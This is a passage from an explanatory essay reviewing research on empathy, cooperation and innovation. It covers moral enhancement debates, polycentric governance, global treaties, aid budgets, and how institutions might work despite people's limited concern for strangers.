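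Suppose a method that suits current conditions is worth 1 and an outdated one is worth 0. On the same scale, working out a suitable method takes 0.5 in effort and copying a colleague's method takes 0.2. 80% of colleagues have a suitable method if conditions have not changed, and none do otherwise. Copying is then better when the chance of a change is below 12.5%. If colleagues' help reduces the effort of copying to 0.1, copying is better until that chance reaches 25%. Members of the more helpful organisation therefore wait for stronger signs of change before they try anything new.

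In the model, performance rises at first as the organisation rewards helping more, because good methods spread easily. Beyond a certain point it falls, because too few people experiment. The decline is smaller when members have more accurate beliefs about customers and competitors, since they recognise change sooner. The best level of helping is higher when conditions change more often, which is unexpected if kindness mainly slows adaptation.

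Helping is an obstacle in the model partly because the model assumes that people help only those who are copying and that nobody invents anything together. Brahm and Poblete acknowledge that the model does not apply to products that need many specialists, such as aeroplanes, for which help between inventors could speed up innovation. People in the model also help in response to prestige and rewards, and feelings play no role.

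Brahm and Poblete found only two published papers in which cooperative norms harmed an organisation's performance. One, on Himalayan climbing expeditions, found that putting the group first helped climbers reach the summit but made them less safe, apparently because teams gave less weight to their most expert members. The other found that open-source software teams whose members returned one another's help did better but were more likely to collapse. By contrast, interviews with 29 British franchise owners suggested that good relations among them led to more local inventions and more sharing.

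Studies of psychological safety, the shared belief that people can speak up or admit mistakes without punishment, mostly suggest that supportive groups learn faster. Amy Edmondson (1996) found that better-led hospital units recorded more medication errors, apparently because nurses there were more willing to report them. *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999) found that, among 51 teams in a manufacturing company, those with more psychological safety asked for more feedback and experimented more. In a study of 47 mid-sized German companies, Markus Baer and Michael Frese (2003) found that new ways of working brought better financial results where employees felt psychologically safe.

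The benefits of psychological safety may also have an upper limit. Liat Eldor, Michal Hodor and Peter Cappelli (2023), in *The Limits of Psychological Safety*, found that performance on routine tasks rose with psychological safety up to a point and then fell. But inventing a product is not a routine task, so their result is more relevant to call centres than to laboratories. Psychological safety also differs from empathy, because a team can welcome bad news and still criticise its members' work harshly.

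### Large populations and small teams

Group size may matter more to innovation than empathy does. In *Innovation in the Collective Brain* (2016), Michael Muthukrishna and Joseph Henrich argued that inventions depend less on lone geniuses than on networks of people who copy, improve and combine one another's ideas. Larger and better-connected populations have more ideas to combine, and the number of possible pairs grows faster than the number of ideas, from 45 pairs among ten ideas to 4,950 among a hundred.

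An experiment by Muthukrishna and colleagues (2014) supports the first step. Participants learned to reproduce a complicated image on a computer and passed on what they learned to later participants. When each person could learn from five predecessors instead of one, skill improved over ten generations.

More people and more connections do not always help innovation. In *Paradox of Diversity in the Collective Brain*, Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues explain that large groups find it harder to coordinate and that people who can all see one another's work tend to copy the same solution. Their paradox is that differences between people supply ideas to combine but also make it harder to communicate.

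In their model, each member of a group divides a limited capacity to learn among several fields. If everyone specialises in a different field, skill is high but nobody understands anyone else. Learning every field lets them understand one another but leaves them with little knowledge of each. A larger population can support more specialists. A small town's only doctor has to treat everything, while a doctor in New York may treat one part of the kidney because other doctors cover the rest of the body.

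Keeping groups partly separate can preserve variety. In *Partial Connectivity Increases Cultural Accumulation within Groups*, Maxime Derex and Boyd (2016) had people combine ingredients to make virtual medicines. In fully connected groups, everyone copied the most successful player and variety soon disappeared. Partly connected groups of the same size explored more solutions and found complex ones that the fully connected groups never reached. The benefit resembles that of independent states trying different policies, but it depended on the subgroups eventually sharing what they found.

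On this account, narrow empathy could slow innovation. People who distrust outsiders exchange fewer ideas with them, so different groups are less likely to combine their discoveries. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues count tolerance and prosociality among the traits that helped humans pass on knowledge. Concern for strangers may therefore help invention by widening the network of people who share ideas, even if concern for particular victims sometimes slows the approval of new inventions.

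The size of the team that makes a discovery is a separate matter from the size of the surrounding population. In *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology*, Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans (2019) analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They counted a work as disruptive if later authors cited it without citing the earlier works it built on, which suggests that it had replaced those works.

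Suppose that of 100 later papers, 50 cite only a work, 30 cite both the work and its sources, and 20 cite only the sources. The work's disruption score is (50 − 30) ÷ 100, or 0.2, on a scale from −1 to 1. Wu, Wang and Evans found that the score fell steadily as teams grew, even when the same people moved from smaller teams to larger ones. Small teams also tended to draw on older and less popular ideas.

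Critics have since questioned the score. It can fall when later authors write longer reference lists, even though the work is no less original. For example, if longer lists lead 20 of the 50 papers that cited only the work to cite one of its sources too, the score falls from 0.2 to −0.2. After accounting for longer reference lists, Alexander Petersen, Felber Arroyave and Fabio Pammolli (2025) found in *The Disruption Index Suffers from Citation Inflation* that the link with team size was very small, and that among teams of eight or more people, larger ones scored higher. Vincent Holst and colleagues (2024) showed that a work whose references are missing from the database automatically gets the highest score. References are missing more often for older papers, which also tend to have fewer authors, so this error could make small teams look more original than they were.

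Small societies are not necessarily more disruptive, even if small teams are. James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA in 1953, but they relied on X-ray images from another laboratory and on decades of chemistry by many other people.

### Comparing whole societies

No study appears to have directly tested whether more empathic societies innovate less, though some of the data needed to do so exist. *Differences in Empathic Concern and Perspective Taking Across 63 Countries* (William Chopik, Ed O'Brien and Sara Konrath, 2017) compared questionnaire scores from more than 100,000 adults and found higher empathy in more collectivist countries. *Culture, Institutions, and the Wealth of Nations* (Yuriy Gorodnichenko and Gérard Roland, 2017) found that more individualist countries were richer and more innovative.

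The two findings together do not establish that empathy discourages innovation. Individualist countries differ from collectivist ones in many other ways, including how readily people challenge authority, and any of these could explain why they innovate more. The questionnaire also relied on people's descriptions of themselves, and its participants were internet volunteers who may not represent their countries. A better test would track innovation in countries or firms as their members' concern for others changed, and would separately measure whether that concern extended beyond their own group.

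## Proposals for governing beyond the reach of empathy

People who accept that human concern has limits disagree about the remedy. Some want to strengthen that concern, with drugs if necessary. Others would rely on safer living conditions, on reasoning, or on institutions that work even when people care little about one another.

### Moral enhancement

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue in *The Duty to be Morally Enhanced* (2017) that people are not morally good enough to handle the technology they now have. For most of history, people could affect only their immediate surroundings, so evolution gave them concern for those nearby and for the near future. Now they can also change the climate for centuries.

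Harm is also easier to do than good. A driver can kill a dozen people by steering into a crowd, but may never get the chance to save a dozen. Technology widens this gap, because a few people with an engineered virus could kill millions. People also feel responsible in proportion to what they personally cause, so they feel little guilt about harms they share with many others. Someone who occasionally cuts across a lawn hardly feels to blame when a thousand walkers have ruined it, and Persson and Savulescu think people feel the same about climate change.

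They doubt that elected governments can make up for these weaknesses. BioEdge's *Are drugs or democracy our bulwark against the apocalypse?* quotes their 2012 book *Unfit for the Future*, which predicts that democracies will probably fail to limit climate change. They propose moral enhancement, which means strengthening altruism and the sense of justice, including through drugs, brain stimulation or genetic changes if researchers can make them safe. They call this proposal cautious, since such methods may never work and would have to accompany moral education and legal reform.

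The evidence that such methods work is thin. The hormone oxytocin can increase trust and generosity, but Persson and Savulescu concede that it may do so only towards a person's own group. In *Augmentation of frontoparietal gamma-band phase coupling enhances human altruistic behavior* (2026), Hu, Moisa and Ruff passed weak alternating currents through volunteers' scalps while the volunteers divided money with anonymous partners. They chose the more generous division about 16% of the time, compared with 15% under sham stimulation. The effect appeared mainly when the volunteer was already getting less than the partner.

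*Beyond attention* (Kappes, Cohn and colleagues, 2026), a drug study that Savulescu co-wrote, found a larger effect. In it, 151 adults took a placebo or one of two drugs that improve attention, then rolled a die in private and reported whether they had won money. People on the placebo reported winning 61% of rolls against an expected 50%, which implies they lied about roughly a fifth of their losing rolls. People on methylphenidate (Ritalin) reported winning 53.7%, which implies they lied about roughly one losing roll in fourteen. But methylphenidate had no significant effect on how much people gave to charity, so the study does not show that it increases concern for strangers. Terbeck and Francis reviewed drug experiments in *The Experimental Psychology of Moral Enhancement* and concluded that attempts to improve moral behaviour in general have more side effects than intended effects.

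Andersson (2014), in *Moral Enhancement Won’t Work For The Very Reason It Is Claimed To Be Desirable*, objects that even if a moral enhancement drug worked, the defects it is meant to cure would stop people from taking it. Someone too short-sighted to give up a cheap flight for future generations is unlikely to take a pill for their sake, and the few people who want to release a virus would be the least likely to volunteer. Persson and Savulescu would allow enhancement without consent in some cases, particularly for children, but that gives great power to the adults who choose the treatment, who are themselves imperfect.

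A general increase in concern may also leave political decisions unchanged. In the earlier example of sheltering a refugee, raising a citizen's concern for compatriots and refugees by the same proportion did not change the choice. Persson and Savulescu reply that moral reasoning must widen concern while biology strengthens it. That is a fair reply, but it leaves the widening of concern, which matters most for government, to reasoning.

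### Safer conditions and wider concern

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell think evolution left more room for improvement. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, they compare hostility towards outsiders to the armour of certain water fleas. The fleas grow spines and helmets only if they detect traces of predators in the water, because armour takes energy to grow and slows them down. On this account, people likewise become hostile to outsiders when they grow up with signs of threat, such as violence, disease or competition for scarce resources. When conditions are safe, they can extend moral concern to more people.

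Their evidence is largely historical. Over the past few centuries, many societies abolished slavery, extended rights to women and minorities, and began to protect animals, although animals cannot reciprocate. Human genes can hardly have changed enough in that time to explain these developments. Buchanan and Powell also explain reversals, arguing that concern shrinks when harsh conditions return or when enough people wrongly believe that they have. Leaders who benefit from fear can therefore narrow concern without any real threat. In *Précis*, a summary of his book *Our Moral Fate*, Buchanan (2020) adds that tribal thinking rules out compromise by turning political disputes into emergencies in which only one side can win.

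Persson and Savulescu (2019), in *The evolution of moral progress and biomedical moral enhancement*, accept much of this but point out that people can lack hostility towards others without caring about them. A safe and prosperous country may trade with its neighbours and still ignore a famine in a place with nothing to sell. People alive today cannot trade with future generations.

The philosopher Hanno Sauer identifies a different gap in *Butchering Benevolence* (2019). Places torn by poverty and ethnic violence most need wider concern, yet by Buchanan and Powell's own account they are the least likely to develop it. He would therefore work around human psychology. For example, millions of strangers cooperate to make a pen because each is paid for their part, and elections give ambitious politicians a reason to serve a majority. He also suggests working on disgust, which he thinks changes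 more easily than empathy. Several societies have stopped treating homosexuality as disgusting within a few decades.

Sauer's approach fits the finding that people cooperate on a large scale when rules give them an incentive to. Yet markets respond to people with money and elections to people with votes, so neither protects foreigners or people not yet born unless someone writes a law to protect them. Persson and Savulescu doubt that voters who care so little about these groups would pass such a law. Their doubt can be tested against what voters say and what governments spend.

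### Reasoned compassion and its critics

In *Against Empathy*, the psychologist Paul Bloom (2016) argues that moral decisions should not rely on empathy, which he defines as feeling what another person feels. He argues that empathy is capricious and can lead to cruelty, as when sympathy for a victim inflames a wish for revenge. A well-known example of its capriciousness is the case of Jessica McClure, a toddler who fell down a well in Texas in 1987. Donors sent her family hundreds of thousands of dollars while many other children went without help. Bloom favours "rational compassion", a wish for others to do well, guided by reasoning about how best to help. The philosopher Jesse Prinz agrees that policy should ignore empathy, and that the question is "not whose suffering touches us most but who needs us most".

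The study of acupuncturists described earlier gives Bloom's argument some support, since their brains responded less to needles but they seemed no less caring. Part of the disagreement is about words, because what Bloom calls compassion is close to empathic concern.

The rest of the disagreement is about motivation. Zaki, in *Empathy Is a Moral Force*, argues that feeling gives moral principles force they would otherwise lack, and that encouragement can overcome people's tendency to avoid empathy. *The Benefits and Costs of Empathy in Moral Decision Making* reports that catching another's pain often leads to helping. Kristin Brethel-Haurwitz, Abigail Marsh and colleagues (2018) scanned people who had given a kidney to a stranger. The donors' brain responses to a stranger's pain and to their own were more alike than other people's were. This does not prove that feeling led them to donate,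 but it is some evidence against the view that feeling ties people to their friends.

Reasoning has biases too. People may prefer a programme that saves 20 of 25 people in danger to one that saves 22 of 300. In the experiments on donations to Rokia, teaching people about bias reduced their gifts to her without increasing gifts to the millions in need.

A government can let public sympathy influence whether to help and use a formula to decide how. Sympathy may be what gets a relief fund created, for example, while the formula determines where the money goes. Bloom's criticism of empathy applies fully to distributing the money, because sympathy would send it to whoever appeared on the news. It applies less to creating the fund, because that depends on voters caring enough to support it.

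### The political dispute since 2025

The argument about empathy became partisan in 2025. In February Elon Musk, who was then leading the Trump administration's effort to cut federal spending, told the podcaster Joe Rogan that "the fundamental weakness of Western civilization is empathy", though he added that people should care about others as long as they don't destroy their own society. Musk was drawing on Gad Saad, a Canadian professor who applies evolutionary psychology to marketing and who popularised the phrase "suicidal empathy". Saad argues that sympathy evolved to help people look after those close to them, but misfires when a state puts illegal migrants or criminals ahead of its own citizens and victims of crime. On this view, a state that cannot refuse sympathetic claims eventually loses control of its borders and budget.

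US Vice-President JD Vance made a milder case in January 2025, citing an old Christian idea that people should love their family first, then their neighbours, their fellow citizens and then the rest of the world. Pope Francis answered in a letter to American bishops that Christian love does not spread outward in circles from one's own interests, and pointed to the parable of the Good Samaritan, who helped a stranger from a hostile people. Other opponents stressed the harm of withdrawing help. A 2025 study in *The Lancet* projected that cuts to the US aid agency USAID could lead to more than 14 million additional deaths by 2030, although such projections depend on how much of the gap other donors and governments fill.

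Bloom criticises empathy for giving distant strangers too little weight, and Musk for giving them too much. Experiments and surveys mostly support Bloom, since people in nearly every country studied favour those closer to them. A state might still help outsiders more than its voters would like, perhaps because officials or courts disagree with them, but that would be a failure of representation. Saad's defenders have a better argument about particular policies. A government may admit more people than it can house because refusing them looks cruel, and the burden may fall on poorer citizens. Whether it has done so depends on the numbers of arrivals, homes and jobs.

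Defenders of empathy can also overstate their case. People can feel empathy for outsiders without knowing which asylum system works, and people with more empathic concern are not less polarised. Neither critics nor defenders of empathy have established that states fall because their people are too kind, or that states would be better governed if everyone felt more empathy.

### Nested and polycentric government

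Elinor Ostrom and the biologist David Sloan Wilson proposed keeping the small groups in which people cooperate most readily and joining them into larger structures. In this arrangement, called polycentric governance, many decision-making bodies at several levels each have some independence under shared rules. A village might manage its own irrigation ditch, a council of villages might manage the canal, and a national court might settle disputes between regions.

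Besides shared fisheries and forests, Ostrom studied police forces in US cities in the 1970s, when many reformers wanted to merge them. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), she reported that no large centralised department her team studied did better than smaller ones serving similar neighbourhoods. Patrolling worked well on a small scale, but crime laboratories and radio dispatch were cheaper for a large area to share. The best size therefore depended on the service, and small forces that shared a laboratory could do better than either a single large force or small forces that shared nothing.

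Wilson argues that cooperation within small groups is not enough. ProSocial World, which promotes his approach, notes that cooperative groups can compete with one another as destructively as selfish individuals do. Helping relatives can become nepotism, national loyalty can lead to war, and economic growth can warm the planet. Every level therefore needs rules that stop its members from gaining at the expense of the level above. Wilson and his colleagues extend Ostrom's design principles to schools, businesses and government agencies, and combine them with psychological training meant to help members act on long-term goals. They cite two Australian government agencies whose progress was tracked for eight years. This evidence comes from the method's promoters and needs outside confirmation. It also does not show how rival states would behave, because both agencies answer to the same government.

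Even within one country, polycentric government can let a rich suburb keep its taxes and leave a poor town next door with bad schools. Correcting this requires a higher level of government to move money between them, and the suburb's residents have to accept that. Small units may also be easier for one employer or family to dominate. Of Ostrom's principles, nesting small units within larger ones distinguished successes from failures least clearly.

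### Problems too large for small units

Climate change is a public goods game with nearly two hundred players of very different sizes. Suppose that cutting a tonne of carbon dioxide costs $50 and prevents $200 of damage worldwide. A country that would suffer 1% of the damage avoids only $2 of it by cutting a tonne alone, for a net loss of $48. If a hundred such countries each cut a tonne, each spends $50 and avoids $200 of damage.

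Ostrom thought people could start cutting emissions without waiting for a global treaty. In *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* (2009), she pointed out that cities and households benefit directly from burning less fuel, for example through cleaner air and lower bills. If the country in the example saved $60 in health costs for every tonne it cut, it would act without any agreement. She also acknowledged that firms might move to places with looser rules and that some places would leave the effort to others. Local benefits can therefore get cuts started, but they will pay for only the cheaper ones.

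Protection against some other dangers depends on the least careful country. Smallpox could disappear only if every country stopped it spreading, which they achieved in 1977 under the coordination of the World Health Organization. If two hundred countries each had an independent 99% chance of success, the chance that all would succeed would be 13%. With weapons, countries also mistrust one another, because a country that disarms first is vulnerable to those that do not. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

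### Stronger global institutions or separate societies

These dangers are the main argument for stronger global institutions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that if mass destruction ever becomes easy, only much more effective global government and policing could prevent it. If one person in a hundred million were willing and able to release an engineered virus, there would be about 80 such people in the world, and better local cooperation would not stop all of them.

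Steven Hoffman, Prativa Baral and colleagues (2022) combined 224 studies of treaties and found that most treaties had failed to produce their intended effects, except those on trade and finance. Enforcement was the only design feature that seemed able to make other treaties more effective. Trade agreements have an advantage because each side can withdraw benefits from a partner that cheats, so they rely on self-interest instead of goodwill.

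Other agreements can use the same advantage. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, restricts trade in the banned chemicals with countries that do not join, and every member of the United Nations has now ratified it. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus calculated that small tariffs on countries outside a climate agreement could make it worthwhile for most to join. Substitutes for ozone-destroying chemicals were fairly cheap, however, while the whole economy depends on fossil fuels. Large countries could also retaliate with their own tariffs.

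A stronger world authority would be risky because no other government would be left to resist it if it went wrong. Sah's argument about concentrated power applies most strongly here. The political theorist Yoram Hazony argues in *The Virtue of Nationalism* (2018) that independent nations preserve mutual loyalty and the chance to learn from different ways of life. Robin Hanson's worry about cultural drift is a more radical reason for keeping societies apart. However, separate societies would still share an atmosphere and be exposed to the same viruses.

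Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* examines how many people should hold power in a future where advanced AI might concentrate it. Having more powerholders makes it more likely that at least one is strongly committed to good values and can bargain with the rest, but also that at least one wants to destroy everything. The table gives the chance that a group includes at least one of each kind, assuming that one person in 10,000 is of the first kind and one in a million is of the second.

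| Number of powerholders | At least one strongly committed to good values | At least one destroyer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | Nearly 100% | 63% |

Forethought estimates that the best number of powerholders is between 10,000 and a million, but the rates in its model are guesses and the model leaves out fairness. The model also gives little support to isolation, because the benefits come from powerholders arguing and trading with one another.

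### Whether voters will support distant strangers

Voters need not care very much about distant strangers to favour helping them, though Persson and Savulescu's pessimism rests on the premise that they care too little. Suppose, as before, that an extra dollar matters half as much to someone with twice the income. A dollar then does 50 times as much good for a foreigner earning $1,000 as for a compatriot earning $50,000, so a voter would favour moving it to the foreigner if she gave him more than 2% of the weight she gives the compatriot. If she believes that nine tenths of the money is lost to corruption or waste, the necessary weight rises to 20%. The survey of 60 countries found that people give a stranger well over half the weight they give a friend, though the strangers and friends it compared were equally well off.

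Support is also high when people are asked directly. Adrien Fabre, Thomas Douenne and Linus Mattauch (2025), in *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies*, asked 8,000 people in France, Germany, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States about a plan to charge for carbon emissions everywhere and pay every person on earth the same amount, about $30 a month. They told respondents that the typical person in their country would lose money, about $85 a month in the United States. Even so, 76% of Europeans and 54% of Americans supported the plan. The researchers also ran a check that let people answer without revealing their opinion on any one policy, and found no sign that respondents were exaggerating to look generous.

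Actual aid budgets are much smaller. According to preliminary figures from the OECD, which tracks aid from most rich countries, its members gave about $174 billion in official development assistance in 2025. That was 0.26% of their combined national income, against a United Nations target of 0.7%, and 23% less than in 2024 after adjusting for prices and exchange rates. It was the largest yearly fall on record, and the United States accounted for about three quarters of it. American aid in 2025 came to less than $100 per American, while the carbon plan would have taken about $1,000 from a typical American.

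Some of this gap probably comes from the survey, because respondents did not have to give up a hospital or a tax cut to support the plan. They were also judging a plan in which every country takes part, whereas a government that raises its aid budget cannot make others do the same. People often cooperate only if others do, so they can sincerely support the plan and still oppose more aid from their own government.

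Mistaken beliefs explain another part. In early 2025, KFF, an American health research organisation, found that Americans on average thought foreign aid took 26% of the federal budget, when the true figure was about 1%. Once people heard this, the share who said the country spent too much on aid fell from 58% to 34%. People also misjudge one another. Peter Andre, Teodora Boneva and colleagues (2024) surveyed about 130,000 people in 125 countries and found that 69% said they would give 1% of their income to fight global warming, but people guessed that only 43% of their compatriots would. Politicians who share that misjudgement will expect to lose votes by acting on global warming.

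Few people choose a party because of its policy on aid. A government short of money can cut aid knowing that the people who lose most cannot vote in its elections. In the United States, the administration dismantled USAID in 2025 without asking voters about aid separately, so the cuts are weak evidence of what the public wanted.

Differences between countries are harder for the pessimists to explain. In 2024 Norway gave about 1% of its national income in aid and the United States about 0.2%, although Norwegians and Americans have the same evolutionary history. Rich countries also spend about a fifth of their national output on pensions, health care and other social programmes, roughly eighty times what they spend on aid. Most of this social spending goes to compatriots whom the taxpayer will never meet. National borders clearly matter, but spending on this scale within them fits poorly with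 a limit of 150 people. Inside the state, courts, tax offices and the expectation of drawing a pension oneself have extended redistribution far beyond people who know each other, but little comparable machinery exists outside it.

### Designing institutions for limited concern

Institutions can start by setting rules for decisions that officials now make under the influence of news and sympathy. The International Development Association, the World Bank's fund for the poorest countries, distributes much of its money by a formula based on population, income and how well each country is run. A photograph of a child that arouses sympathy for one country doesn't change the result. But donor governments still decide how much to pay into the fund, so news and sympathy can still affect the total.

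A rule also needs consequences for breaking it. In 2015 the British Parliament made spending 0.7% of national income on aid a legal duty, but a government that missed the target only had to explain itself to Parliament. The government cut aid to 0.5% in 2021, and in 2025 it announced a further cut to 0.3% by 2027 to pay for defence. Aid is easier to cut than pensions because it has no comparable group of voters who expect to receive it. A commitment that several countries make together, with penalties for leaving, is therefore likely to last longer than one made by a single parliament.

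Large agreements can begin small. In Roberto Weber's laboratory groups, newcomers who had seen a group's good record kept up its high effort when they joined. The Montreal Protocol grew in a similar way. Governments first agreed to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals. Three years later, once industry had found substitutes, they agreed to phase out those chemicals completely. Unlike Weber's players, though, a country can always gain by shirking, so monitoring and penalties have to grow with the agreement.

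How much independence each unit should have depends on whom its mistakes affect. If one town adopts a poor method of teaching reading, its own pupils suffer, and neighbouring towns can see the results and choose differently. Towns will learn more from each other if they publish comparable test scores and do not all buy the same scheme in the same year. A laboratory that lets a modified virus escape, or a state that cools the planet based on its own estimate of the risks, imposes the results on its neighbours before they can choose differently. For such decisions, the unilateralist's curse is a reason to require agreement beforehand. In most government work, including refuse collection, schools and policing, mistakes mainly affect the unit that makes them.
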